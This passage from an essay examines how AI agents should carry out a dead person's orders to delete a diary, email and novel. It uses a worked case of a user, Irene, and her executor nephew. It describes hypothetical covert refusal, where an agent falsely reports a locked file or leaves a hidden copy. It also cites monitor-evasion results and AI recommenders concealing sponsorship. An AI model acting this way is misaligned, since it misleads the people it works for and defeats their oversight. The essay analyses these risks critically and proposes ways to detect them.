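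Mirsky recommends starting with cases in which the agent and the people it works with fully share goals, as a guide robot and its user do. An author who wants her novel deleted does not share that goal with heirs who want to sell it. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit an agent's ability to disobey. A nephew who wants the novel might tell the agent that his aunt was depressed when she ordered it deleted, and an agent trained to look for reasons to spare manuscripts would be easy to convince.

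### One model across many estates

If Brod misjudged Kafka, he made one mistake about one friend, whereas an AI model may handle the same kind of instruction for thousands of families. Suppose 10,000 people each leave an order to delete a diary, and each order goes to a different human executor, who has an independent 10 percent chance of misreading it. About 1,000 orders will go wrong, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. If the same AI model handles every order instead, and there is a 10 percent chance that it misreads orders of this kind, the expected number of mistakes is still 1,000, but there is a 90 percent chance of none and a 10 percent chance of 10,000.

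Real models are less uniform than this, since their answers vary with the wording of an order and the details of the case. Their errors are still likely to be related, so an executor who asks a second agent for its opinion may learn little if both run on the same model. Developers can correct a shared mistake for everybody once they find it, but the correction won't restore diaries that agents have already deleted.

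A policy shared by many agents can also do more damage to people's confidence that anyone will follow their instructions after they die. The public may never hear about one executor who keeps a diary the dead person wanted destroyed, but if a popular model regularly does this, thousands of families will see it happen and may expect their own instructions to be treated the same way.

The developer should therefore publish the policy before people rely on it. Someone who reads that an agent will not delete unpublished books can choose a different agent, as Hume could choose another publisher after Smith expressed doubts. An agent that knows it would decline an order should also say so when the user gives the order.

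### Open and covert refusal

People can question an executor about his reasons and check his answers against his letters. An AI agent can also explain its actions, but its explanation may not match what led it to act. Developers use software monitors to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In a safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra models, OpenAI reports that the models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that told them to try. These results do not show that Astra hides its reasons in ordinary use, and OpenAI found it less likely overall than another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

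An agent can also mislead people by leaving things out. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 AI models that recommended products to users. Most favoured sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship without lying outright.

An agent trained to avoid irreversible harm might hide its reluctance to delete a novel that its dead author wanted destroyed. It could report that the file was locked, and her executor would waste weeks on a fault that did not exist. Or it could delete one copy and leave another where the heirs would find it, and the executor would believe he had carried out her wishes. If the agent said, "I have not deleted the novel because I think she may have changed her mind", he could look at its evidence and, if he disagreed, delete the file himself.

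Covert refusal might save more novels, since an executor who knows that a file exists can destroy it. But it takes the decision away from everyone who could correct the agent. It also makes the agent's other reports harder to trust, because an executor who learns that the agent falsely reported a locked file has to wonder whether it really deleted the diary.

A single family would find covert refusal hard to detect, because one failed deletion looks like an ordinary fault. Developers could look for it by comparing many similar tasks. For instance, they could ask an agent to delete a promising novel in some trials and a file of old invoices of the same size in others. If the agent failed more often with the novels and did not say why, it would not be fit to act for an estate.

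### Asking a simulation of the dead person

An executor might train a model on a dead author's letters, diaries and books and ask it whether she meant what she wrote. The answer could sound very like her and still be wrong, because a model may learn her style without learning when she would change her mind.

After a person dies, nobody can measure how often a simulation of her is right about her wishes, because she can't check its answers. Someone could test the simulation while she is alive by having it predict her answers to a hundred questions and then asking her. A score above the 68 percent that human surrogates achieve in medical studies would be impressive, but it would be little evidence of how well the simulation handles the rare case in which she gave a clear order and did not mean it.

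Even a very accurate simulation would often mislead an executor. Suppose again that 10 percent of orders to destroy papers are not meant, and that a simulation classifies 95 percent of orders correctly, whether or not they were meant. Out of 1,000 orders, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that were not meant, but it would also wrongly classify 45 of the 900 that were meant. About a third of the orders it classified as not meant would therefore have been meant. The 95 percent figure is invented and is probably too high.

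A simulation also adds no evidence to the writings that went into it. If the author's letters don't mention the novel after 2019, any answer about what she thought of it in 2026 is a guess, and repeating the question doesn't add evidence. An executor could keep rephrasing the question until the simulation produced, in the author's style, the kind of permission that Dmitri Nabokov imagined from his father.

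Making the simulation may itself break the instruction. If an author wanted her diary deleted unread, training a model on it puts its contents into software that other people can question, and the model may retain passages after the diary is deleted.

An agent can make better use of her writings by searching them, if she allowed this, and reporting what it finds. An executor can check a report such as "On May 3 she wrote to her editor that she had started revising the book." Some of Hu and Long's Christian participants wanted their agents to speak about them but never as them, because an agent that spoke as the dead seemed to them close to a séance. The same rule would help executors with no religious objection, because it separates what the author wrote from what a model guesses she would say.

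### "When I die, delete my journals, my email and my novel"

Suppose Irene gives her AI agent an instruction about some files. Her will leaves everything to her nephew Marcus and names him executor, but it doesn't mention the files.

**Questions to ask in life.** The agent should treat the instruction as the start of a conversation, because Irene's answers are worth far more than anything it could work out later. Asking about every small task would be tiresome, but this order is irreversible and will take effect when she can no longer explain it. The agent could ask her:

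- Why do you want each of these deleted?
- Does "my novel" include the copy you sent to your friend, or a later draft if you finish it?
- May anyone open the journals to check what they are?
- May Marcus use your email to find bank accounts before I delete it?
- What should I do if a publisher offers to take the novel?
- Should I go ahead even if Marcus or I think it is a mistake?
- Who should decide if Marcus can't?

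Suppose she says that the journals are private, that the email is clutter, and that the novel isn't good enough yet. Because she said "yet", the agent should ask whether she would still want the novel deleted if she died while revising it, so that Marcus doesn't have to argue about what she meant. It should date her answers, remind her of them once a year, and suggest that she put the important ones in her will. A rehearsal like Hu and Long's could catch other mistakes. She might discover, for example, that deleting her email would also delete the only copies of her wedding photographs.

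The agent should not treat silence as proof of death. Suppose that each year 2 in 100 people like Irene die, and another 4 go silent for a month because they are in hospital, have lost their phone or have switched services. An agent that assumed death after a month's silence would be wrong two times out of three, and some of those users would return to find their journals deleted. The agent could instead respond to the silence by stopping its posts and contacting Marcus.

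Before deleting anything, the agent should confirm the death with an official registry or a court, using contact details it finds itself rather than those in a message announcing the death. It should then try to reach Irene in every way it knows and wait, perhaps for a month. As in Hu and Long's design, any authenticated reply from her should cancel the deletion. If she is alive but has lost the capacity to decide, the agent should leave the files alone, because her instruction was about her death.

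**Authority.** Once the death is confirmed, the agent should stop acting in Irene's name, which includes sending replies, making purchases and clearing old files each month. It should tell Marcus what she asked for and which payments keep her files online. A human agent would lose authority on learning of her death, and her conversation with an AI agent does not give it the powers of an executor. Under the American rules on digital assets, either her email provider's own setting or a written record of her wishes might govern the email. The novel and the journals on her laptop now belong to her estate, so the agent needs Marcus's permission or a court order before it deletes them.

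Irene wanted her journals deleted for privacy, and that reason still holds after her death. The agent should keep them closed and ask Marcus to approve deleting them unread. If they describe her sister's illness or a former pupil's confession, those people's interests probably favour deletion too. The main exception would be if there were a specific reason to think the journals contain evidence somebody needs, in which case a court could decide which pages to look at.

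Unlike a human executor, an AI agent can delete a journal without displaying a page to anyone. Mackereth caught glimpses of Larkin's diaries as she shredded them, and could not forget what she saw. The agent must also delete what it made from the journals, such as summaries, search indexes and its own stored memories of them. It should tell Marcus about any copies it cannot reach on a company's servers.

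Irene thought of her email as clutter, so a short delay in deleting it would hardly harm her. Marcus may need it to settle the estate. If the law allows him access, the agent could search for bank statements, debts and tax letters and show him only those, which would protect Irene and her friends better than giving him the whole account. The agent might miss something, so Marcus should be able to ask a court for a wider search if the results leave out an account he knows about. When he has settled her affairs and no claim is pending, the agent can delete the email, and her friends will still have their copies of what she sent them.

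**The novel** is the hardest of the three cases because it might be worth something, deletion is final, and Irene said only that it was not good enough yet. If she finished it and sent it to publishers a month before she died, the reason she gave no longer applies, and the agent has good grounds to think the order has lapsed. If she left the draft untouched for ten years and repeated the order each time the agent reminded her, the agent has almost no grounds to think so. In either case, the agent should not publish the novel or read it to decide whether it is worth keeping. It should give Marcus the instruction and her dated answers, including any that support deletion.

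**Sealing.** While Marcus decides, the agent can encrypt the novel so that nobody can read it without a key. It could split the key between Marcus and a lawyer so that neither can open the file alone. If they later decide to destroy the novel, deleting every copy of the key would make all the encrypted copies unreadable, including those in old backups. Copies made before the encryption, such as the one Irene sent to her friend, would still exist.

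Encryption is safer than a locked trunk in some ways, but it can also lead to the novel being destroyed by accident. This will happen if Marcus loses his part of the key, and it may happen if the hosting bill goes unpaid and the company deletes the files. The seal therefore needs an end date, perhaps a year after the death, and a rule for what happens then. If Irene had said "even if you think it's a mistake" and no new evidence has turned up, the agent should delete the novel, provided that Marcus or a court has given it the necessary permission.

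**Handover.** An AI agent cannot ask a court for instructions in its own name, so it has to pass unresolved questions to someone who can. If Marcus refuses to act, or wants to keep the novel although the evidence indicates that Irene meant her order, the agent can tell him it disagrees and suggest that he ask a judge. It should not post the file online or secretly delete it. If there were no executor, it would have to wait for a court to appoint someone. At the end, the agent should give Marcus a record of what it deleted, what it kept and what it declined to do, and then shut down. The record should explain the agent's reasons without quoting the private material.

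### The case for simply obeying

Irene might find this exasperating. She may have given the order to a machine because she did not trust her nephew to carry it out, just as Larkin got a separate promise about his diaries. If the agent takes the matter to Marcus, her wishes depend on him again. An agent that always obeyed would let her keep writing in her journals without worrying about who would read them.

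Obedience also avoids most of the errors described above. A model that reads a clear order as insincere will often be wrong, and it may repeat the error in thousands of estates. If an agent never looks for hidden wishes, a relative can't sway it with claims about what the dead person really wanted. Covert refusal is easier to spot, since any failure to delete would count as a fault. Users would also know what to expect from the agent.

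These are strong reasons for the agent not to overrule Irene on its own judgment, but weaker reasons to delete everything the moment she dies, because a waiting period and a check with the executor also guard against forged death notices, misunderstood instructions and the loss of other people's files. Her reason was clear for the journals, and she feared a human reader, so the agent should do everything it lawfully can to obey, including telling Marcus that she wanted nobody to look at them. For the novel, the agent can promise her only that it will not be the first to argue for keeping it.

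If Irene wants more certainty than that, the agent should tell her how to get it while she is alive. She can put the order and her reasons in her will, and name an executor who agrees with it. She can also delete the novel herself, and the agent can offer to help her do it right away.
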